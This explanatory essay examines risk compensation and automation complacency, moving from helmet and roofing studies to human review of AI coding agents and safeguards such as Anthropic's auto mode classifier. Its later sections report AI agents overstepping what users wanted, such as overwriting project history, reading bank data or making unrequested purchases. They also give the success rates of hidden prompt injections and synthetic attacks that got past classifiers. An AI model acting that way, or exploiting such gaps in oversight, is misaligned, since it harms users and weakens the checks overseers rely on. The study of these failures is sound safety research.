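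Research on skiing has the same weakness. Some studies have found that skiers with helmets go faster on average and take more risks overall, while others have found no link between helmets and risky skiing. Both results could reflect who chooses to wear a helmet rather than the effect of wearing one. Suppose half the skiers on a mountain ski at 60 km/h and half at 40 km/h, and a helmet changes nobody's speed. If 80% of the fast skiers and 40% of the slow ones wear helmets, skiers with helmets average 53 km/h and those without average 45 km/h. If helmets are equally popular in both groups, the gap disappears.

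### Drivers who overtake a cyclist

In 2007 the psychologist Ian Walker tested whether drivers overtake cyclists differently when the cyclist wears a helmet. He attached a distance sensor to his bicycle and rode in ordinary English traffic, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. About 2,500 vehicles overtook him. On average, drivers left 8.5 cm less room when he wore the helmet, out of a typical gap of 1.2 to 1.3 metres.

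This differs from risk compensation by the wearer, because the helmet does not protect the driver. A driver might think that a helmeted cyclist is more skilled, or that a collision would do less harm. In either case, the cyclist could lose some of the helmet's benefit without riding differently.

Olivier and Walter reanalysed the data in 2013. They argued that the study was large enough to make a very small effect statistically significant, and that the effect disappeared when they looked only at whether each driver had left at least one metre. Walker later reanalysed the data and disagreed with their conclusion.

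Sorting passing distances into two groups discards information, so the lack of a significant result at one metre does not prove that the helmet made no difference. If every driver had moved 8.5 cm closer, close passes would have become more common, because some drivers who would have left just over a metre would have left less. But Esmaeilikia and colleagues, including Olivier, report that close passes were similarly common with and without the helmet, and that the difference appeared among drivers who left more than two metres. Leaving 2.2 metres instead of 2.3 adds hardly any danger.

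Walker's experiment was more realistic than the other helmet experiments because his drivers faced real traffic and did not know they were in a study. However, Walker was the cyclist, and Radun and Lajunen note that he knew his hypothesis and could have affected the drivers without realising it, for instance by turning his head more often when he rode without a helmet, as if he were about to change direction. The study is reasonable evidence that other people may notice a safeguard and respond to it, but poor evidence that their response causes more injuries.

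### When a law changes who cycles

Helmet laws can change injury figures without changing how anyone rides. Suppose a town has 1,000 leisurely cyclists, of whom 1% are injured each year, and 1,000 fast ones, of whom 3% are injured. That makes 40 injuries a year, or 2% of cyclists. If a helmet law leads half of the leisurely cyclists to stop cycling, there will be 35 injuries among 1,500 cyclists, or 2.3%, even if the helmets do nothing. A supporter of the law could cite the lower total, and an opponent could cite the higher rate as proof of risk compensation.

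Fyhri and colleagues surveyed 1,504 Norwegian bicycle owners and proposed in 2012 that the apparent failure of helmet laws was more likely due to a change in who cycles than to risk compensation. Helmet wearers in the survey tended to be fast cyclists, though they broke fewer traffic rules.

It is uncertain how much helmet laws reduce cycling. In 1993, researchers at Monash University in Australia estimated that the number of cyclists fell by 36% in the first year of a helmet law and was still 21% below its pre-law level in the second. A 2011 review for the Queensland government found little evidence that such laws discourage cycling, and in a 2018 meta-analysis Høye judged the evidence mixed.

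Høye also found that helmet laws reduced head injuries by 20% and serious head injuries by 55%. If cycling had fallen by 21% in all the places studied, the risk of a head injury per cyclist would not have fallen (0.80 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.01), but the risk of a serious head injury would still have fallen by 43% (0.45 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.57). So even a drop that large could not explain most of the fall in serious head injuries, and any riskier riding did not cancel out that fall.

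Observers in New South Wales watched cyclists before and after the state's helmet law, which raised helmet use among those aged 16 and over from 25% to 77%. Slightly more cyclists obeyed traffic rules afterwards, which resembles the result for Newfoundland's belt law. However, this may be because some careless cyclists disliked helmets and stopped cycling. The observers would have had to follow the same people to rule that out.

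The same problem arises with AI agents. If a new filter attracts beginners, or frequent approval prompts drive away impatient users, the number of incidents per user will change even if everyone who stays works as before.

### Closer to the edge of a virtual roof

In an experiment on construction safety, Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller asked participants to lay shingles on a real section of roof with a 27-degree slope. The roof stood on a flat floor, but a surrounding projection made it seem about 20 feet above a suburban street, with simulated wind and noise. The participants were 33 students with at least a year of construction experience, according to Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment*.

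Participants did the job under three levels of protection, in random order. At the lowest level, they had a hard hat, gloves and knee pads, but nothing to prevent or stop a fall. At the next level, they also had a fall-arrest system, a rope and harness that catches a falling worker. At the highest level, they had the fall-arrest system and a guardrail along the edge. Sensors on their heads and ankles recorded where they stood and how they moved.

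When they had more protection, the participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it more and spent longer exposed to a fall. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) reports that risk-taking increased by up to 55%. A dissertation from the project, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies*, reports that participants also had more near misses and showed less stress, and that thrill-seekers were among the most affected.

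This is much stronger evidence of changed behaviour than the helmet experiments. The order was random, the equipment was relevant to the danger, and the data came from sensors rather than self-reports. But the participants knew they could not fall 20 feet, and professional roofers who have seen colleagues fall might be more careful. Each participant also experienced all three levels, so part of the effect may be a response to the contrast between them, as in some of the seat-belt experiments.

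Participants responded more strongly to the guardrail and rope together than to the rope alone. This fits the view that people react more to measures that prevent accidents than to measures that make them less severe. The design can't confirm this, because participants with both were also better protected overall. Testing the guardrail alone would have separated the two explanations.

The 55% figure does not establish the dissertation's conclusion that risk compensation can negate the benefits of safety equipment. Suppose serious falls are proportional to time spent near the edge, and that time rises by 55%. Total falls would then increase only if the equipment prevented less than about 35% of falls per minute (1 − 1 ÷ 1.55 ≈ 0.35). If it prevented 90% of them, total falls would still drop by 84.5%, so the extra time would offset about 6% of the equipment's benefit. Standing near an edge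 is also part of a roofer's job, and a guardrail makes it safer.

### Masks, by choice and by order

Face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic allow a test of the idea outside sport and construction, in the presence of a real danger. De la Garza and colleagues cite a study in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, kept a greater distance from others than people without masks did. They argue that people who freely choose one precaution tend to add others, while people under orders may resist. It is at least as likely that people who were worried about infection both wore masks and kept their distance, and they might have stood further away even without a mask. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, another study from the pandemic, reports shorter distances, and the two findings can both be true.

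The study of American mask orders by Yan and colleagues is less affected by this problem, because individuals did not choose when an order would begin. People under an order spent up to 24 fewer minutes at home. However, some may have gone out more because they expected *others* to be masked, and the phone data do not show whether they did so for that reason or because they trusted their own masks.

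Whether the extra outings cancelled the benefit of masks depends heavily on where people went. Suppose someone used to spend four hours a day among other people and now spends 24 minutes more. If masks protect equally well everywhere, they need to cut transmission per minute by only about 9% to offset the extra time. If all 24 minutes are instead spent in restaurants, where people take their masks off to eat and each minute is five times as risky, the extra time carries as much risk as 120 unmasked minutes elsewhere. Masks would then have to cut transmission during the original four hours by half.

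### Feeling safer, getting used to it and watching others

In the experiments where the equipment protected against the danger and people's behaviour changed, their sense of safety usually changed too, as it did for the Oslo cyclists and the roofers. This supports the idea that feeling protected drives the change in behaviour, but does not prove it, because the researchers controlled the equipment but not how safe people felt. A more direct test would give everyone the same safeguard and truthfully tell some of them that it is weaker than it looks.

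Habit complicates any test of adding or removing a safeguard. If experimenters switched off an AI agent's filter for people who had used it for a year, those people would probably become more careful, as the habitual cyclists did. That result wouldn't show that new users become careless by the same amount when they first get a filter. An hour-long trial with new users could understate the effect, because it would miss carelessness that takes months to develop. To measure both the immediate and the gradual effects, researchers would need to assign the filter at random to new users and follow them until using it became routine.

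The overtaking and mask studies are also a reason to observe people other than the one who is protected. A programmer may use an agent just as carefully after the company puts it in a sandbox, while a colleague who reviews the agent's code reads less closely after hearing about the sandbox. Researchers who looked only at the programmer's usage records would measure an offset of zero.

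## Studies of people who supervise automation

Someone who reads an agent's code less closely because it ran in a sandbox may be showing automation complacency rather than choosing to take more risk. Attention is limited, and people gradually shift it toward whatever seems to need it. Psychologists have measured complacency mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where they can plant failures and count how many of them participants catch.

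### Watching a system while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

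After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So people could spot the failures, but they stopped looking closely enough when they had other work to do.

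Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explained complacency as a learned way of dividing attention, according to *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016). Each time someone skips a check and sees nothing go wrong, they have saved effort, so they become more likely to skip the next one.

If this account is right, a programmer who approves an agent's actions while writing other code should miss more problems than someone who only reviews. The reviewer's advantage might not last a whole working day, however, because people also become less vigilant when they monitor for a long time.

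### Missed problems and wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because an automated aid did not alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

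On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

On average, they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they did not make these errors because they overestimated it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

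The aid still helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gained 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and lost 6.2 on the other 12. If they had watched the gauges and map as closely as the students without the aid, they would have kept the whole gain, so watching less closely offset about 55% of it (6.2 ÷ 11.2). This calculation weights every event equally. If the errors the aid caused were more than 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented, it would have done more harm than good.

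Professionals also follow wrong advice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human colleague. Those who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, and the label made no difference.

The 40% figure does not measure how much the wrong advice hurt, because accurate advice may have helped. Suppose physicians scored 80% with accurate advice and 48% with inaccurate advice, and would have scored 70% alone. Wrong advice would then have lowered their score by 22 points and accurate advice would have raised it by 10, so advice would improve their average score as long as it was wrong less than about 31% of the time.

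### Two people watching the same system

Deployers who worry that one reviewer will miss something may add another. Skitka used the same simulation and a similar aid to test the effect of adding a second person. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both students in each pair were responsible for spotting events. One also steered and pressed the buttons, while the other solved multiplication problems.

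Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would have been easy to detect. According to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people trained about automation bias followed wrong advice less often but missed just as many unannounced events.

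Skitka recorded people's errors but not how often they checked. The partners may have checked less because they relied on each other, or they may have checked as usual and missed the same events.

Cymek and colleagues measured checking directly. They asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Besides two other tasks, participants had to verify 144 diagnoses by an automated system, clicking to reveal two readings for each. Half the participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

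People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average (78%), and people with a partner fully checked 85 (59%). The gap widened during the session because people working alone gradually checked slightly more and people with a partner slightly less. Psychologists call putting in less effort when working with others social loafing.

On average, at least one member of each pair checked 125 of the 144 diagnoses (87%), compared with 112 for people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their results don't establish that, because a study of 36 people could easily miss a real benefit. If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, each pair would have checked about 137 diagnoses. The best estimate is therefore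 that loafing cancelled about half the benefit of a second person, although this is very uncertain.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so skipping a check did no harm. In the two experiments in Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even the partners' combined performance was no better than that of one person alone. People who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and their combined performance was better. The people who expected only a team evaluation were evidently able to check properly but had less reason to, which fits Sagan's warning that people shirk when others are on watch.

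A second checker would normally still help even if each person found 25% fewer failures in a pair than alone. If partners miss failures independently, such a pair finds more failures than a person working alone who finds less than 89% of them. The 2018 experiments showed no benefit from a second checker, which suggests that people working alone were already very good, that partners missed the same failures, or that the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

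### Checking after a robot

Partners in the chemical plant worked at the same time and could not see each other's results. AI safeguards more often work one after another, so a reviewer sees only what a filter has passed. In a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products that another person had already checked. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second checker checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

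*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested the same arrangement with a robot as the first checker. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that students moved with the mouse. This let the computer record how much of each image they uncovered and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but in the last 80, five of the 24 defects were unmarked.

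Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, and students working alone found 4.23. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent similar amounts of time on it and said they had tried hard. The students working after the robot therefore seem to have looked at the boards without paying full attention. *Lean back or lean in?* cites a similar result for pilots, most of whom looked at a display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong.

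The evidence for inattention is weaker than it first appears. The difference in detection is based on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The tests of area and time also left out the last 80 images, where the robot made its mistakes.

The effect on total missed defects depends on which checker was there first. The table covers all 96 defects in the experiment and assumes that students left the robot's correct marks in place.

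| Inspection | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Student alone | About 19 |
| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then student | 1.7 |
| Robot, then student as attentive as one working alone | 0.8 |

Adding the robot to a student's inspection reduced missed defects from about 19 to 1.7 instead of the expected 0.8, an offset of about 5%. Adding a student to the robot's inspection reduced them from 5 to 1.7, an offset of 22%. A deployer that puts a good filter in front of an existing reviewer may therefore lose little of the filter's benefit. One that adds a reviewer behind an existing filter should expect less from that reviewer than tests of the reviewer alone suggest.

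If people can look at something without attending to it, a company can't rely on logs of how long its reviewers spend on each item. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a safety layer and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who opens every file and scrolls to the end may still be ineffective.

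### Drivers with partial automation

Unlike the students in these experiments, drivers risk their lives if they miss a failure. Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands and eyes when using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving unassisted. Some did so while still meeting the system's attention requirements, because nudging the steering wheel every few seconds was enough.

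People evidently relax even when they are in danger. But drivers decide when to switch the system on, and may do so mostly on quiet roads, where they would be more willing to pick up a phone even without it. Eating a sandwich at the wheel is also closer to risk compensation than to complacency, because the driver gets something in return for looking away.

Crash records show no clear safety benefit from partial automation. In July 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister institute published research on Nissan and BMW cars. They found no statistically significant reduction in crashes from partial automation beyond that from crash-avoidance systems such as automatic emergency braking. CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes* (2024) quotes the president of IIHS, who called partial automation "a convenience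 feature like power windows or heated seats".

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, so it doesn't free the driver's attention for other things. That may be one reason for the contrast with partial automation. But emergency braking also directly addresses a particular type of crash, so it could work better even if drivers with partial automation never looked away.

Distraction could have cancelled out a benefit of partial automation, or there may have been no benefit. The insurance data can't show which is true, because they don't record whether the system was on or the type of road. If a tenth of claims came from drives with the system on, and it prevented a fifth of those, total claims would fall by only 2%. IIHS therefore also compared police-recorded crashes but found little evidence of a benefit there either.

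### When checking less is sensible

People should check a reliable automated system less than an unreliable one, since otherwise automation would save them no work. A drop in checking is therefore not enough to show complacency. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on an AI model beyond its warranted capabilities, and also treats relying on it too little as a failure.

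They note that researchers often count someone as overreliant for accepting an output that turns out to be wrong. That is too strict as a test of whether the person chose badly. Someone who accepts 1,000 outputs without checking and suffers one trivial error may have made good use of their time. A fairer test considers what the person could have known beforehand. A check is worthwhile if:

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × harm this prevents > cost of checking

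People check too little if they skip checks that would pass this test when it uses the system's true reliability and counts harm to others as well as to themselves.

Suppose an agent's action has a 1% chance of a fault that would cost $1,000, and a review costs $2 and catches half of all faults. The review prevents $5 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. If a filter then removes 80% of faults, the review prevents only $1 of harm, which is less than it costs. But if the action affects a live database and a fault would cost $10,000, the review still prevents $10 of harm. A sensible user would therefore stop reviewing routine actions once the filter is added but keep reviewing dangerous ones, and a user who cuts back equally on both is probably complacent.

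Skitka's students don't meet this test in one respect, because they gained nothing by watching less. Students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, and found the work just as hard. The students who worked after the robot didn't save any time, though they may have saved mental effort. Neither group lost anything by missing a fault, so the experiments don't show that people would be as careless when they could lose their job over a mistake.

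Some of the loafing in the chemical plant was reasonable. If a partner checks 59% of the diagnoses, a second person's checks add something only for the other 41%, so each check is worth less than it would be to someone working alone. The partners' main problem was that neither knew which diagnoses the other had checked. They could have covered all 144 diagnoses with fewer checks if they had split the list.

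Using a phone while driving with partial automation on is justified only if the benefit outweighs the risk, including the risk to other people.

Users also need to know how reliable a system is, and a record without faults is weaker evidence of this than it seems. After 300 actions without a fault, users can be 95% sure only that the fault rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough to stop checking changes to scratch files, but with the costs in the example above, each skipped check on a change to a live database could still cost $50 on average.

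### Why attentive people miss rare failures

The better a system works, the harder its remaining failures are to catch, even for a reviewer who never loses concentration. Suppose the reviewer stops any action that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold. Dangerous actions look more suspicious on average, but some look harmless, and some safe actions look alarming. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also stops more safe ones.

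If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as stopping a safe action, and p is the share of actions that are dangerous, the best rule is to stop an action when:

(likelihood of this appearance if dangerous ÷ likelihood if safe) > (1 − p) ÷ (100 × p)

As dangers become rarer, p falls and the right-hand side rises, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence before stopping an action. The table shows how well a perfectly attentive reviewer would do if the reviewer's suspicion followed a bell curve for each of the two types of action, with averages three standard deviations apart.

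| Dangerous share | Dangers caught | Safe actions stopped | Dangers missed per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 24% | 106 |
| 1% | 93% | 6.7% | 66 |
| 0.1% | 77% | 1.2% | 23 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 0.12% | 5 |

If a filter reduces the dangerous share of actions from 1% to 0.01%, this ideal reviewer's catch rate falls from 93% to 49%, but the number of dangerous actions missed per 100,000 still falls from 66 to 5. With the old threshold, it would have fallen to less than one, so the change in threshold offsets about 7% of the filter's benefit. But keeping the old threshold would have meant stopping about 6,700 safe actions per 100,000 to catch nine dangerous ones, which few users would tolerate.

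The rarity of unmarked defects may explain part of the drop in detection after the robot. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, while students working after the robot had only five that it had not marked, all near the end. With so few to find, they may have needed stronger evidence before marking a faint scratch. Rarity is a less plausible explanation for Skitka's results, because anyone who looks at a gauge can tell that it is in the red zone.

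Real reviewers also do worse than this ideal when a failure is of a kind they are not looking for. Shin describes an experiment in which radiologists searched a chest scan for lung nodules, and 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added, including many who had looked straight at it. Similarly, a reviewer who checks an agent's code for bugs could miss an instruction to send out customer data.

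Reviewers could catch a much larger share of dangerous actions in a test with planted dangers than in everyday work. If one action in ten is dangerous during the test, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 in everyday work, reviewers have more reason to be suspicious and get more practice.

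## Controlled experiments with safeguards on AI systems

In the largest experiment on people reviewing an AI agent, each person was shown one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless prompts. Anthropic commissioned the experiment to compare human reviewers with auto mode, the automated check that is now the default in Claude Code. The experiment is good evidence that people review badly, but weak evidence on whether a safeguard makes them review worse, because every tester had the same safeguard.

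### How auto mode works

Most actions never reach the part of auto mode that judges them. Auto mode first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and commands the user has chosen to always allow. It ignores user rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The agent can also freely edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control.

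Everything else, including most shell commands and any change outside the folder, goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

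The second stage gives up some safety for convenience. Anthropic tested the system in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

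Anthropic has since published lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

| Dangerous actions | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping in real staff sessions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
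| Commands planted in front of testers, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks after improvements, August | Not published | 7% |

The classifier's miss rate was highest on the only real cases. The classifier may have improved since March, but invented attacks also tend to be more blatant than the mistakes of an agent trying to help. Deployers therefore can't rely on the 7% to estimate how much protection auto mode gives against such mistakes.

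A filter's benefit also depends on the model behind it. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models running auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there was little for auto mode to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a similar automated check cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Attacks therefore succeeded about 65 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol with its check as against the Claude models without auto mode. OpenAI has since updated its check, which could change the ranking, but a deployer who chose a more vulnerable model because a filter was available could lose far more protection than the filter added.

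### One dangerous command per session

In the August experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' blocking rate fell as sessions got longer, while the rate for auto mode's classifier stayed flat.

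Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Testers alone missed 910 commands, and auto mode alone missed 116. These figures imply that the two together would have missed 110.

If a deployer put the classifier in front of these reviewers and they stopped reading altogether, misses would fall by 794 instead of 800, an offset of less than 1%. The offset is small because these reviewers catch very little to begin with. For auto mode to backfire among them, they would have to delegate about eight times as much (910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8) or let the agent do far more dangerous work.

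A careful reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions would let through more than three times as many after switching to a classifier that misses 17%, even if they delegate no additional work to the AI. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

It is hard to judge from the testers how many real users are that careful. The testers were not working on their own code, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They also had little reason to think that a bad command could hurt anyone. A test environment is a kind of sandbox, and people who know they are in one may sensibly read less. The 13.6% could therefore partly reflect risk compensation, but the study had no comparison group working outside the test environment.

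The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, probably in part because of approval fatigue. But testers who click through prompts without reading also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester, some of the fall could be due to which testers got that far.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default. That interest is unlikely to explain the gap between 14% and 89%, but it could have affected the choice of commands. A classifier with written rules against destructive commands should do especially well on clearly dangerous ones.

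Most importantly, no tester reviewed prompts with auto mode running as a second check. The classifier judged the same commands separately, so the experiment compares the two checks but doesn't test how one affects the other.

### Rules that users write themselves

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without professional software backgrounds different safeguards for a simulated personal assistant. They supervised the assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping, in which it attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

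One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. A second group of 44 had automated review. A model let eight of the required actions through and referred the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

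After statistical adjustment, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review, although the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People approved the other 133 themselves when the assistant asked.

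Yan attributes this to a gap between preference and commitment. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which let them keep deciding case by case but settled nothing in advance. That explains why so many decisions came back to them, but not why they then approved more overreach than the other groups. People asked to approve each action had settled nothing in advance either, and they approved 40% of the overreach. The figure was 46% with automated review, and rule writers approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. If the rule writers had also approved 40%, their safeguard would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did, so their higher approval rate accounts for the whole shortfall.

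Risk compensation could explain this result if people who had just set limits felt protected and approved requests with little scrutiny. But people who had chosen "ask" may also have seen the prompt as a sign that their rule was working and treated approval as a formality. Or writing rules about spending and deleting may have led people to think about the type of action instead of whether the task called for it. The groups differed in when people made decisions, how many prompts they saw and whether they had a set-up stage, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences affected the result.

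Two other possible explanations are weaker. The first is that rule writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", so the comparison of approval rates left out people who had chosen "never". That can't account for much, because 31 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask" for spending, and 61% of those 31 approved $12 of travel insurance, compared with 35% of the people who were asked to approve each action. The second is that Yan recruited extra people for the rule group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap between the rule group and the per-action approval group was larger, at 25 points.

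A higher approval rate also does not prove carelessness, since some people may have wanted the insurance. Yan did not record how closely anyone read the prompts. Rule writers took about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for people who approved everything and 12 for those with automated review, but these timings are ambiguous because each group saw a different mix of actions. All three groups also reported about the same sense of control, whereas risk compensation would normally require the rule writers to feel better protected.

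The comparison between the other two groups has received less attention, but it is more relevant to filters. Automated review spared one group eight harmless prompts, which should have helped them catch overreach if fatigue was the main problem. They approved slightly more overreach than people who saw all 18 prompts, though the difference could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts, because 18 prompts in a day are probably too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers may have felt after 50.

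### Code that has passed a check

Software checks create a similar problem, because people can mistake a pass for proof that the code is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants had to get the code for each task through automatic checks before handing it over. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks missed.

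Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of the misses reflect limited skill, since beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Some participants may also have trusted the passing result too much, but everyone in the study had the checks, so it is unknown how many defects they would have found without them.

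The order of the tasks gives weak evidence of complacency, which should ease after a visible failure. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. This is consistent with participants briefly paying more attention after a failure, but the second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

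### Changing only what people believe

A few experiments leave the real protection unchanged and vary only what people believe about it. *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) did something similar with a different belief, and found that people took more risks when they expected a machine to make them better at a game. According to a summary by the research institute HIIT, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, 27 people played a card game while wearing a device that did nothing but that they thought was an AI-controlled brain interface. The study shows that a sham device can change behaviour, but expecting to choose better cards is different from expecting a filter to catch mistakes.

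A closer test used safety certificates. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much an adviser should invest for them. About three-quarters had an AI system as their adviser. Some of these people read nothing about its quality, some read that a well-known German inspection body had certified it, and some read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would work correctly.

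On average, people handed over about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof. These differences could be due to chance, and stated trust did not rise. But the study can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Given how widely the answers varied, the proof could have changed the average by between about −€3,000 and +€12,000, or −6% to +23%. If a proof halved the harm per euro invested, extra delegation at the top of that range would offset 23% of the benefit. The money was imaginary. Participants also had no way to check the adviser's work, so the experiment can't show whether assurance makes people check less.

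*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested a safeguard closer to a safety net. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group knew beforehand that they could edit the transcript before submitting it. A second group knew that an AI system would also point out personal details for them to remove, and a third could not edit. If a safety net encourages risk, the first two groups should have revealed more about themselves during the interview than the third.

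Participants do not seem to have revealed more because they knew they could edit their messages later. Messages were about equally long in all three groups. The final transcripts and the reported effects of editing imply that, before editing, people who could edit freely had revealed roughly 0.25 personal details per message, the same as people who could not edit. Those expecting AI help had revealed about 0.18. But participants had never used the editing tools before, and they might become less careful after several interviews in which the tools had worked.

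Editing with AI help cut personal details by 41%, while free editing increased them by 2.6% because some people used it to add to their answers. Both groups felt equally in control, and Li and colleagues warn that free editing may create a "false sense of safety". People who overestimate their protection can be left exposed even if the overestimate doesn't lead them to take more risk.

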